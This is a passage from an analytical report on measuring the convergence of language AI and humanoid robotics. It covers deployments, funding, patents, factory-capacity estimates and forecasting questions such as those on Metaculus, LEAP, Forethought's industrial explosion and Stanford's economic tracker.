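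Humanoid makers usually report how many robots they have placed with customers. An AgiBot executive said the company had sold more than 20,000 robots in total and had more than 1,000, or about 5%, working in Chinese factories, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Chimelong, a Chinese theme-park operator, expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year, which would be about as many as AgiBot has in Chinese factories. Galbot says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots, including some in about 200 shops.

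Even a robot in a factory may be controlled by a person. HumanoidMegaHub describes AIR, a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI, as "teleoperated from day one" and reports that it passed reliability tests of 98% in real factories. If a person was controlling the robot during those tests, the 98% measures the hardware and the operator together. It would be good evidence that the robot's arms and hands are adequate, but not that a model can do the job.

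A better measure of useful work is the number of paid hours during which nobody controls the robot:

autonomous paid hours = robots × paid hours per robot × share of time without human control

Suppose one company has 1,000 humanoids that greet visitors for two paid hours a day, and operators control them 80% of the time. Another has 100 robots that pack boxes for 16 hours a day and need a person 5% of the time. The first fleet is ten times as large, but it works 400 autonomous robot-hours a day, compared with 1,520 for the second.

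Intervention rates also determine how much labour a robot saves. If a robot needs help four times an hour for three minutes each time, it takes up 12 minutes of a person's hour. One person could look after at most five such robots, and fewer in practice because two may get stuck at once. At one intervention an hour, the limit would be 20. A software update could rapidly increase the number of robots one person can look after, with no change in shipments.

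There are few published figures on paid work. Figure's 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW come to about 26 hours a week, less than one full-time job. AgiBot and Galbot advertise fleet sizes without giving hours, contract renewals or intervention rates. Renewals would be especially informative, since a customer who has used a robot for a year knows whether it was worth the money. In principle, rental makes renewals easier to observe, and Counterpoint describes it as a major business model for humanoids in live performance and automated shops. However, a robot that moves between ten short rentals could easily be counted as ten deployments.

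### Following the money

Investment in humanoids boomed in early 2026 and then fell sharply, at least in China. Monthly investment in the sector fell 75%, from a peak of 35.4 billion yuan (about $5.3 billion) in June to 8.7 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in October, according to figures from the Chinese business publication Caixin, quoted in Modern Robotics & A.I. The June figure exceeds State of AI's estimate of about $3 billion for humanoids in all of 2025, so the two sources probably define the sector differently.

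Share prices moved just as sharply. Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan in August, and they reached 1,100 yuan on the first day of trading. They fell to 405.1 yuan by mid-October, then rose back to 745.7 yuan by the start of December. Two other companies, Leju and Fine Motion, suspended or withdrew their plans to list in September. The robots themselves could not have changed enough to justify such large price movements.

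The drop in investment could become a useful test, because general language models improved quickly during the same autumn. If humanoid funding stays low and robots keep improving at the same pace, that will support the one-development reading, since the improvement must be coming from something other than the robot makers' own spending. If robots stall, the borrowed-component or side-by-side reading will become more plausible. It is too early to tell, because companies that raised money in June will still be spending it well into 2027.

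Longer funding series are hard to interpret because there is no agreed definition of robotics. VerWey cites an estimate that investors have put about $100 billion into robotics since 2018, half of it into American start-ups and 24% into Chinese ones. The estimate includes any venture deal with "exposure" to robotics, and VerWey considers it inflated. In narrower data from PitchBook, which tracks venture capital, warehouse robotics received $20.5 billion over five years and humanoids received $4.6 billion, so tracking only humanoid funding would have missed more than four-fifths of the combined total.

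### Papers and patents

Counting research articles is another possible way to detect two fields merging. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published VerWey's primer, maintains a database of scientific articles for this purpose. It contains about 258,000 robotics articles from 2018 to 2023, or 14% of all AI articles in those years. The number of robotics articles per year grew by 47% over the period.

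| Country | Share of robotics articles, 2018 to 2023 | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28% | About 10 |
| United States | 16% | About 19 |
| Japan | 7% | About 6 |

China published more articles, but American articles were cited at a higher rate. Multiplying each country's article count by its citation rate gives similar totals, about 720,000 for China and 780,000 for the United States. Seven of the ten most productive academic organisations were Chinese, but none of the ten leading companies was. Those companies included Google and NVIDIA, which also build language models.

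The main problem for tracking convergence is that the data end in 2023, the year Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" (VLA), so they cover almost none of the period in which VLAs spread. Citation counts lag even further. The database also counts robotics articles whether or not they involve language models. The share of robotics papers whose system contains a pretrained LLM or VLM would be more useful, and researchers could calculate it from the text of new papers within weeks.

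Patents are slower still, and their totals depend on the counting method. Analysts may count each patent or group the filings for a single invention into a family, and they may use the filing date or the grant date. Earlier research from the center found that Chinese robotics patents grew much faster than those of the rest of the world from 2015 to 2019, but that inventors filed the vast majority for use only inside China. Bank of America later put the United States ahead, with 34% of the technology industry's robotics filings in the last quarter of 2023, compared with 24% for China. Neither result shows which country makes better robots or whether the inventions use language AI.

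In the center's investment data, 327 American and 263 Chinese robotics companies received investment over about a decade, far more than the 60 in Britain, which ranked third. But VerWey's series for the number of deals also stops in 2023, before most of the large funding rounds for robot foundation models.

### When AI laboratories take up robotics

Companies that build language models offer more direct evidence of convergence than sales figures do. A theme park may buy a robot without caring how its software works, so a rise in sales is almost equally likely under all three readings. A model shared between a chatbot and a robot is much more likely if the two fields are one development. If a laboratory also uses the same staff and chips for both, a breakthrough in one can quickly reach the other.

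Not every connection is equally informative.

| Connection | Example | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries a laboratory's model on a robot | Researchers tested whether DeepSeek R1 could help train a robot to play checkers | Weak, since DeepSeek need not work on robotics itself |
| A laboratory or its partner supports a robot maker | Microsoft's partnerships with Figure and Sanctuary AI | Weak, since either side can leave |
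| One company builds both kinds of model | Amazon | Moderate, since the teams and models may be separate |
| One model does both jobs | Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Strong, since the robot's reasoning depends directly on the general model |

Amazon works on both language models and robotics. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a language model for software engineering and agents, in the same week that HumanoidMegaHub reported on the company's robot model. Amazon also runs the robots and designs AI chips. VerWey reports that in 2024 it brought in the technology of Covariant, which had developed models for warehouse robots. If Amazon built its robot model from Ergo or another general model, that would support the view that language models and robotics are one development. If separate teams trained the two models on different data, Amazon's ownership of both would be weaker evidence for that view.

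Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, also sells these resources to other robot makers. 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026) reports an interview with Sri Elaprolu, a director at AWS. Elaprolu said that better reasoning in foundation models had changed robot programming. Developers once had to write instructions for each situation in advance, but a robot can now observe a room and plan a route around a table. Some developers of world models have begun to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

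Elaprolu's remarks support both main readings. Progress in general models has made robots easier to program, but a developer who wants a robot to work in a hotel may still have to tune even a leading model for that setting. AWS earns money from both the models and the tuning, so it has an interest in both readings.

Other laboratories have combined language models and robotics to different degrees. Google uses a general model for robot reasoning and a separate VLA for movement. Meta created a humanoid division in its Reality Labs unit, where VerWey says it is applying its Llama language models to robot control. Meta has since set up a physical AI research hub in Fremont, California, across the street from a robot school that Agility Robotics opened in July 2026. Tesla is converting a car plant in the same city to build its Optimus humanoid. Engineers can move between language AI and robotics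 more easily with so many employers nearby, but this proximity does not show that any have done so. For OpenAI, the painting demonstration with Astra is better evidence of convergence than the reported reopening of its robotics division, because the demonstration involved the company's general model.

Convergence can also start with the robot makers. AgiBot has been developing its own foundation model, GO-3, and Galbot has built VLAs for industrial work. Like language-model developers, these companies now need expensive chips and machine-learning researchers. That makes the fields more alike, but it doesn't necessarily make robots depend on progress in language models. Counterpoint describes combining VLAs with world models as an emerging approach, so the next generation of robot models may get more of its knowledge from video.

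An outside observer could track the parts that language models and robotics share with a short annual survey of the largest robot developers. The survey would record which pretrained model each new robot model was built on, who made that pretrained model and when it was released. A shrinking delay between the release of a general model and its use in robots would support the view that language models and robotics are a single development. The survey could also count researchers who have published on both subjects, since the names on papers are public.

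### How fast could factories grow?

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly manufacturers could build robots if better models suddenly made robots capable of most manual work. They assumed a surge in demand at the end of 2027, with plenty of money, and estimated annual production rates for the end of 2030. They left out robots that help to build more robots, which could speed up later growth.

Denain and Rivière first extrapolated current trends. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. They call this highly speculative because production starts from a tiny base and most purchases are for research or marketing. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If production grew from 16,000 in 2025 by doubling every seven months instead of six, it would reach about 20 million in 2031.

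The 2026 figures so far suggest a doubling time closer to seven months than six. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000, a little over three times its 2025 total. Doubling every six months would have produced 64,000.

The table shows how much earlier surges in demand accelerated production. The middle columns give the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, and the last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

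| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

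Denain and Rivière used accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. They assumed that humanoid production would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Accelerations of 1.4 and 2.2 would raise that growth to 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, annual production would be 200,000 × 3.5³, or about 9 million, at the low end and 200,000 × 5.5³, or about 33 million, at the high end. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

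Wartime production is an imperfect comparison. Governments could order car factories to make tanks, but they are unlikely to order them to make household robots. However, the market for a machine that replaces manual labour could be much larger than the market for tanks. Denain and Rivière therefore also examined the physical limits on production.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build if funding were not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes more than two years, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

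To estimate the space required, they used Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it would reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, similar to the output of car factories. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

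The assumed factory output is one of the weaker parts of the estimate. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, so the assumed output is 12 to 40 times the actual output. The factory may be making few robots because it has few orders, in which case its current output would understate its capacity. But nobody has yet shown that it can reach the assumed rate.

The staffing estimate has a similar problem. Based on battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière suggest that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but the reduction would have to be very large to close that gap.

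**Components** limit how many robots manufacturers can build, even if they add assembly lines. The most important are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the basic humanoid in the estimate needs six. If all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

| Component | Humanoids that one year's world output could supply |
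|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Supplies of cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are far from limiting production. The listed ceilings are too high in one respect, because other industries will keep buying the parts they cover. More dexterous hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators per hand. If most makers adopted hands that complex, a humanoid could need three times as many reducers, and the ceiling would fall to about 170,000.

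Denain and Rivière expect this ceiling to rise, with reducer production at least doubling by 2028 and quadrupling by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think production could grow 10- to 30-fold, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips. However, a world total may overstate the supply available to factories outside China. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that China will require export licences for robot joints from 29 December 2026, so a Western factory could run short while Chinese suppliers have parts to spare.

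Combining the constraints gave these estimates of annual production at the end of 2030:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière think the low figures are achievable for all three kinds of robot. The middle range is their central estimate for quadrupeds, but they call it ambitious for drones, and for humanoids it depends on reducer production expanding rapidly. They think 20 million quadrupeds is plausible, but a billion drones would be hard to reach, and more than 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well.

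The humanoid estimates are lower than the historical comparison suggested because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts. They also depend on robots becoming far more useful than they are now. IDC, which doesn't make that assumption, forecasts about 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, a third of the lowest figure in the table.

Demand currently seems to limit shipments more than supply does. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese makers had thousands of orders, but that some experts believed demand was lagging behind the capacity to build humanoids. New factory capacity is therefore weak evidence that robots have become more capable. Capacity is more useful for interpreting shipment counts after a breakthrough. If a language model suddenly made humanoids useful, shipments might take a year or more to respond, so a flat count during that time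 would not show that the breakthrough had failed.

### Discounting announcements

Factory plans and large orders appear long before the robots do, but they can be unreliable leading indicators. The usual example is Foxconn, which promised a million robots but had installed 40,000, or 4% of the target, two years after its deadline. VerWey adds that more recent numbers are lacking. Claims about fully automated "dark" factories, such as those of Siemens and the Chinese retailer JD.com, are also hard to assess, because outsiders do not know how many robots these factories contain or how to compare them.

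A company can also withdraw a robot soon after launching it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms in a warehouse. By late February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations, although it said the underlying technology would continue to support employees. Any list of deployments that included Blue Jay would have had to drop it four months later.

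People remember Foxconn and Blue Jay because they went wrong, so these cases do not show how often announcements fail. Some forecasts prove too cautious. In August, Counterpoint predicted that humanoid shipments would exceed 50,000 in 2026. To reach that number, makers need to ship only about 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

How much to discount an announced order depends on its conditions. Suppose a warehouse company announces that it will buy "up to 1,000" humanoids if a trial succeeds. If the trial has a 40% chance of success and similar customers have bought an average of 300 robots after a successful trial, the expected number is 120. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. To get them, an observer would have to record each announcement's number, deadline and conditions on the day it appeared, then check at the deadline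 how many robots were doing paid work. AGCO's plan to put Agility's Digit robots in its farm-equipment factory in Kansas in 2027 would be a good first entry.

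## How forecasters track it

A record of announcements and deadlines can be used to check companies' promises. Forecasters try to predict when events that nobody has promised will happen, such as the first robot that can look after a home. Some answer questions about timing on public websites or in expert surveys. Others model how fast robots could multiply, or watch economic statistics for signs that machines are replacing labour. Their predicted dates can differ by decades, often because they are predicting different things.

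| Method | What it asks | What settles it | What it reveals about convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction question | Will an event happen by a certain date? | Written rules and someone's judgement | Little, unless the rules separate language from physical skill |
| Expert panel | Which of several futures is most likely? | A later vote, or nothing | Little, if each future combines the two |
| Growth model | How fast could robots multiply? | Nothing directly, but observers can check its inputs | How AI research might speed up robotics |
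| Economic tracker | Is the economy changing as theory predicts? | A statistical rule | A late signal from industries that make physical goods |
| Personal scorecard | What will or won't happen by a certain year? | The forecaster | What a robotics expert expected before language models took off |

### Household robots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question on whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030. Forecasters put the probability at about 45% in October 2025 and 50% in November. By July 2026, it had reached 74%, and the number of forecasters had grown from about 70 to 112.

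The easiest condition to meet is the price, which must be below $20,000. New Atlas describes Domo, a humanoid that starts at $2,999 and, according to its maker, can learn tasks from demonstrations. The robot maker 1X says its household humanoid, NEO, can learn from internet video. The Robot Report gives NEO's early-access price as $20,000, so any discount would bring it under the limit.

The harder condition is learning from video, which could mean two things. A manufacturer might train a robot's model on video before selling the robot, as 1X does, and then fine-tune it on robot data. Or the owner might show the robot a video of an unfamiliar chore and have it do the chore. The second is much more difficult, but the question's title does not distinguish between them. The title also does not set a success rate, so a robot that learned to fold shirts from a video but usually failed might still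 count.

Metaculus users list "Resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that make a yes more likely, alongside falling prices for Chinese hardware and progress in learning from video. Some of the rise from 45% to 74% may reflect forecasters' belief that vague criteria favour a yes. Even a clear yes would be weak evidence of convergence, because cheap Chinese hardware and a video model could be enough to produce it with little use of language models.

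Other questions on the site cover narrower abilities. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) concerns a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy, which forecasters expected in 2041. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) concerns a manipulator that costs under $1,000, which they expected in 2032. In November 2025, the estimate for a "reliable and general household robot" was April 2032, with a range from March 2029 to December 2037, though only 53 people had made a forecast.

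*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, shows how demanding such a rule can be. Manifold's rules may differ from those of Metaculus, but they spell out what "reliable" and "general" mean. Before 2030, a robot must:

- do at least five of six kinds of household work: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care;
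- fail no more than 5% of the time and take no more than five times as long as a person;
- cope with pets, fragile objects and homes on several levels;
- adapt to the household's routines and spoken requests.

Independent reviews must document all this in real homes. Bettors put the probability at 52% in July 2025.

Figure's Helix 2.5 is well short of that standard. It succeeded in 56% of its trials and used a separate model for each of three chores. Checking whether a robot meets the standard would also take many trials, because showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time takes about 60 trials without a failure. Checking five chores separately would take about 300.

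A household robot would need both language and physical skills to meet these rules, but it would qualify regardless of where those skills came from. Manifold could add a second question on whether the first robot to qualify will choose its movements with a model that also powers a chatbot. A yes is much more likely under the one-development reading than under the others.

Counting sales avoids some of the arguments about what robots can do. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic work before 2031. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast of 510,000 humanoid shipments of all kinds in 2030. Steady growth to that level would total only about 1.1 million shipments from 2025 to 2030. The question is also scheduled to resolve on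 31 December 2029, a year before the sales period ends.

### General AI and a model Ferrari

Metaculus' best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has far more participants. In early December 2026, about 1,900 people had contributed, and the estimate was 15 April 2030. The question's rules include a robot, although many readers would take the estimate as a forecast for chatbots and their successors.

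Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the question's rules as of March 2026. A "single unified software system" has to pass several tests. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and answer at least 90% of a broad set of academic questions correctly. With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, at least once.

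This rule gives language and robot ability a single date, the later of the two. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to pass the language tests in 2027 and build the car in 2030, while another expects it to build the car in 2027 and pass the last language test in 2030. Both will answer 2030, although they disagree by three years about the car.

The question also requires the system to be "unified", so a forecast depends partly on whether one system will do both jobs. The best chatbot and the best assembly robot would not count if they ran on unrelated software, even if together they met every other condition. A chatbot that delegates the assembly to a separately trained VLA, as Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can do, would be a borderline case.

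The estimate moved 29 months earlier between March and December 2026, from September 2032 to April 2030. General models began to control robot arms well during that period, but they also improved at almost everything else, so the change does not show that forecasters became more optimistic about robots. In October 2026, Metaculus also showed an estimate of September 2027 for a "weakly general" system, 38 months before its estimate at the time for the full version. That gap does not measure how long robots need to catch up, because the two questions also have different language tests. Separate forecasts for the conversation and car tests would be much more useful.

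### Expert panels and bundled scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026 it used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that left robots out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it by 2050.

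LEAP's date is 20 years later than Metaculus's, even though Metaculus requires a robot. LEAP sets a much higher standard for office work, and its panel answered before the advances of the following autumn. The panel may also have been slow to adjust its forecasts. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Differences like these make it impossible to estimate the delay for robots by subtracting one survey's date from another's.

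Another LEAP question covers both language and physical abilities. It describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and each scenario includes robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used three similar scenarios to survey economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public.

| Scenario | Examples of non-physical work | Examples of physical work |
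|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI does almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis go anywhere people can drive |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

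An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, which rules out most robot demonstrations. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be slow in some areas and rapid in others, but asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best "on balance". The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability, but we can't tell from that figure what economists expect from robots.

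The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose, for example, that respondents score each area 1 for slow, 2 for moderate and 3 for rapid, then choose the scenario closest to their average.

| Respondent | The four other areas | Robotics | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rapid | Slow | 2.6 | Rapid |
| Ben | Rapid | Rapid | 3.0 | Rapid |
| Chloe | Moderate | Rapid | 2.2 | Moderate |

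Ana and Ben give the same answer, although Ana expects robots that need help with a dishwasher and Ben expects robots that can work anywhere. Chloe expects much better robots than Ana but chooses a slower scenario.

The bundling also affects the economic forecasts. Economists in the study expected that, if progress were rapid, the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. In that scenario AI automates both office and manual work, so the estimate does not apply to a future in which AI replaces paralegals but not cleaners. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and less about how quickly it will arrive. Some of that disagreement could be about robots, if some respondents took the physical half of the scenario more seriously than others did.

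Separate questions about language AI and robotics would help, but they would not be enough to measure belief in convergence. Suppose two experts each see a 50% chance of rapid progress in language AI and the same chance in robotics. The first thinks rapid progress in robotics is 80% likely if language AI advances rapidly and 20% likely if it doesn't. The second thinks it is 50% likely either way. Their separate forecasts are identical, but the first expert sees a 40% chance that both fields will advance rapidly, while the second sees only a 25% chance. A survey can detect this difference by asking how likely rapid progress in robotics is with and without rapid progress in language AI.

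### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP's first report also misstated the results of its scenario question. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error, and titotal, a blogger on the same forum, explained it in detail.

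titotal distinguishes the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will choose it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

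0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The share of panellists is harder still to estimate, because the best answer depends on how the survey scores it. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the best guess is a little over a third under squared error and 20% under absolute error. LEAP used squared error, but few people would work out the best answer during a survey whose scenarios filled three and a half pages. One respondent, an experienced forecaster, later admitted misreading the question.

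The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design because they can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that the error did not affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable but recommended also asking for the plain probability of "rapid" progress. Asking both is better, because 23% could reflect a confident forecast about AI or a low opinion of the panel.

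A vote in 2030 could make progress in robotics even harder to track. If language AI has advanced rapidly and robots have not, the result will depend on how much weight each panellist gives to robotics.

Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, in which household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional human guidance. Forecasters who expect less than that by 2030 have no lower option. Bouchard noted that even Metaculus forecasters, who tend to be optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. The comparison is imperfect, since a robot that manages one chore with help is far easier to build than a reliable general one. Still, forecasters who choose "slow" may not expect robots as capable as the ones described.

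### Forethought's industrial explosion

Some forecasters expect language AI to transform robotics by doing robotics research. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, outlines how this might happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras, gives each worker advice and reorganises factories. Forethought estimates that better-run firms could triple output, more productive workers could double it, and office workers who switch to manual jobs could double it again, for a total of roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. In the third, very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, which Forethought calls nanotechnology.

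Forethought expects robotics to lag behind cognitive automation because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, data on them is expensive to collect, and the real world causes problems that don't arise in software. Robot technology also improves more slowly, with its efficiency doubling every one to four years by Forethought's guess, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

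Forethought makes two estimates of how fast the second stage could begin, both of which assume today's machines and unlimited cheap AI labour to run them. The first compares the value of America's manufacturing equipment and buildings with the value of what manufacturing produces each year. The second calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost if it worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker.

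| | Factories making more factories | A robot paying for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = about 2 years | $100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year = 5 months |
| Reasons it could take longer | Labour costs, construction time | New factories cost more than rented space, and fast construction costs extra |
| Reasons it could be faster | Factories run all night, and AI makes them 2 to 4 times as productive | AI replaces paid human planning and design |
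| Result | A year or less | About a year or less |

(Forethought prints the manufacturing figures in billions, but they are clearly trillions.) The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, so a one-year doubling time would be a very large change. Yet Forethought ends its appendix by saying that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Over a decade, the number of robots would grow about 1,000-fold with a one-year doubling time and about 10-fold with a three-year one.

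The difference grows if robots become cheaper as production increases. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the number of robots initially doubles in one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The total approaches six years, by which time growth would have reached whatever physical limit applies. If the initial doubling time is three years, the total approaches 18 years.

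The first calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, and Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment that is slow to improve could slow the whole process. The second values a robot's work at today's wages, though millions of tireless robots would probably push wages down. Denain and Rivière, who left out robots that build robots, found that a shortage of gears alone could restrict humanoid production for years.

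Adoption can be slow even when a robot works. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls visiting a university where simple wheeled robots delivered lunch. The speaker expected them to spread everywhere, but six years later they were still uncommon, even though the company behind them had grown much larger. The speaker suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread.

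The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a more general objection in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that people confuse the speed of research and publicity with the speed of adoption. By his account, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshape the economy have needed over 50 years of large-scale use. These precedents are a good reason to doubt a sudden boom in the next few years. They are weaker evidence against Forethought's actual scenario, because no earlier technology could take over the engineering and management needed for its own spread.

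If Forethought is right, robotics could come to depend on language AI even if robots' own models were built without it, because AI would design the motors and plan the factories. Comparing robot policies with and without a pretrained vision-language model would not reveal this dependence. Better indicators would be how long companies take to design a new robot or build a factory, and whether the number of robots starts doubling in less than six years. In the first stage, output would rise before robot numbers did, so robot shipments would be a late indicator.

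### Stanford's economic tracker

An industrial explosion would eventually appear in national statistics. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", in which growth accelerates because machines replace labour. He concluded that it was not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this analysis monthly with 12 indicators.

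The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software), and a rising share of computers and software within that capital. It dropped two others because they are hard to measure: how easily capital can replace labour, and how much productivity growth official accounts miss. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise, but the lab argues that it could fall once each machine produces more.

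To grade an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how the series might have moved from its 2010 level if the trend had held. It then compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of takeoff, one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory.

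| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computers and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth, two measures of productivity growth, interest rates, energy use, and two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
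| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of the 12 indicators earned a mild or strong grade, compared with the two or three or so expected by chance, but many of the indicators move together. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Capital's share of income was rising before ChatGPT existed, so its strong grade may have little to do with AI.

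Most of these indicators could rise even if AI automated offices but not factories. The supply-chain measures are the most relevant to robots. They measure how much of the spending on a product goes to capital instead of workers, both at the company that makes it and at all its suppliers. Suppose a $100 gadget contains $60 of parts. If the gadget maker pays workers $30 of the remaining $40, and the parts makers pay workers $30 of their $60, capital receives $10 from the first and $30 from the second, or 40% of the price. At 100%, machines would be making the product and all its components without paid labour.

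For electronics, this share is flat or falling slightly, while the software indicators are rising. That pattern fits language AI advancing without much physical automation. But it is weak evidence against convergence, because robots could run on the latest general models for years before they noticeably changed wages in a supply chain.

### Two forecasting records

State of AI wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. It now says that its doubts about commercial uses were reasonable and may still prove right. Its mistake was to assume that investors would wait for those uses. One funding round at Figure accounted for more than $1 billion of the roughly $3 billion invested in 2025, but investment would have risen by about 40% even without it.

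Chinese funding fell in autumn 2026, too late for the prediction to come true. State of AI usefully concluded from the failure that a robotics forecast should specify whether it concerns technical ability, repeat orders, costs or investors' enthusiasm. It also deserves credit for having publicly counted the prediction as a failure.

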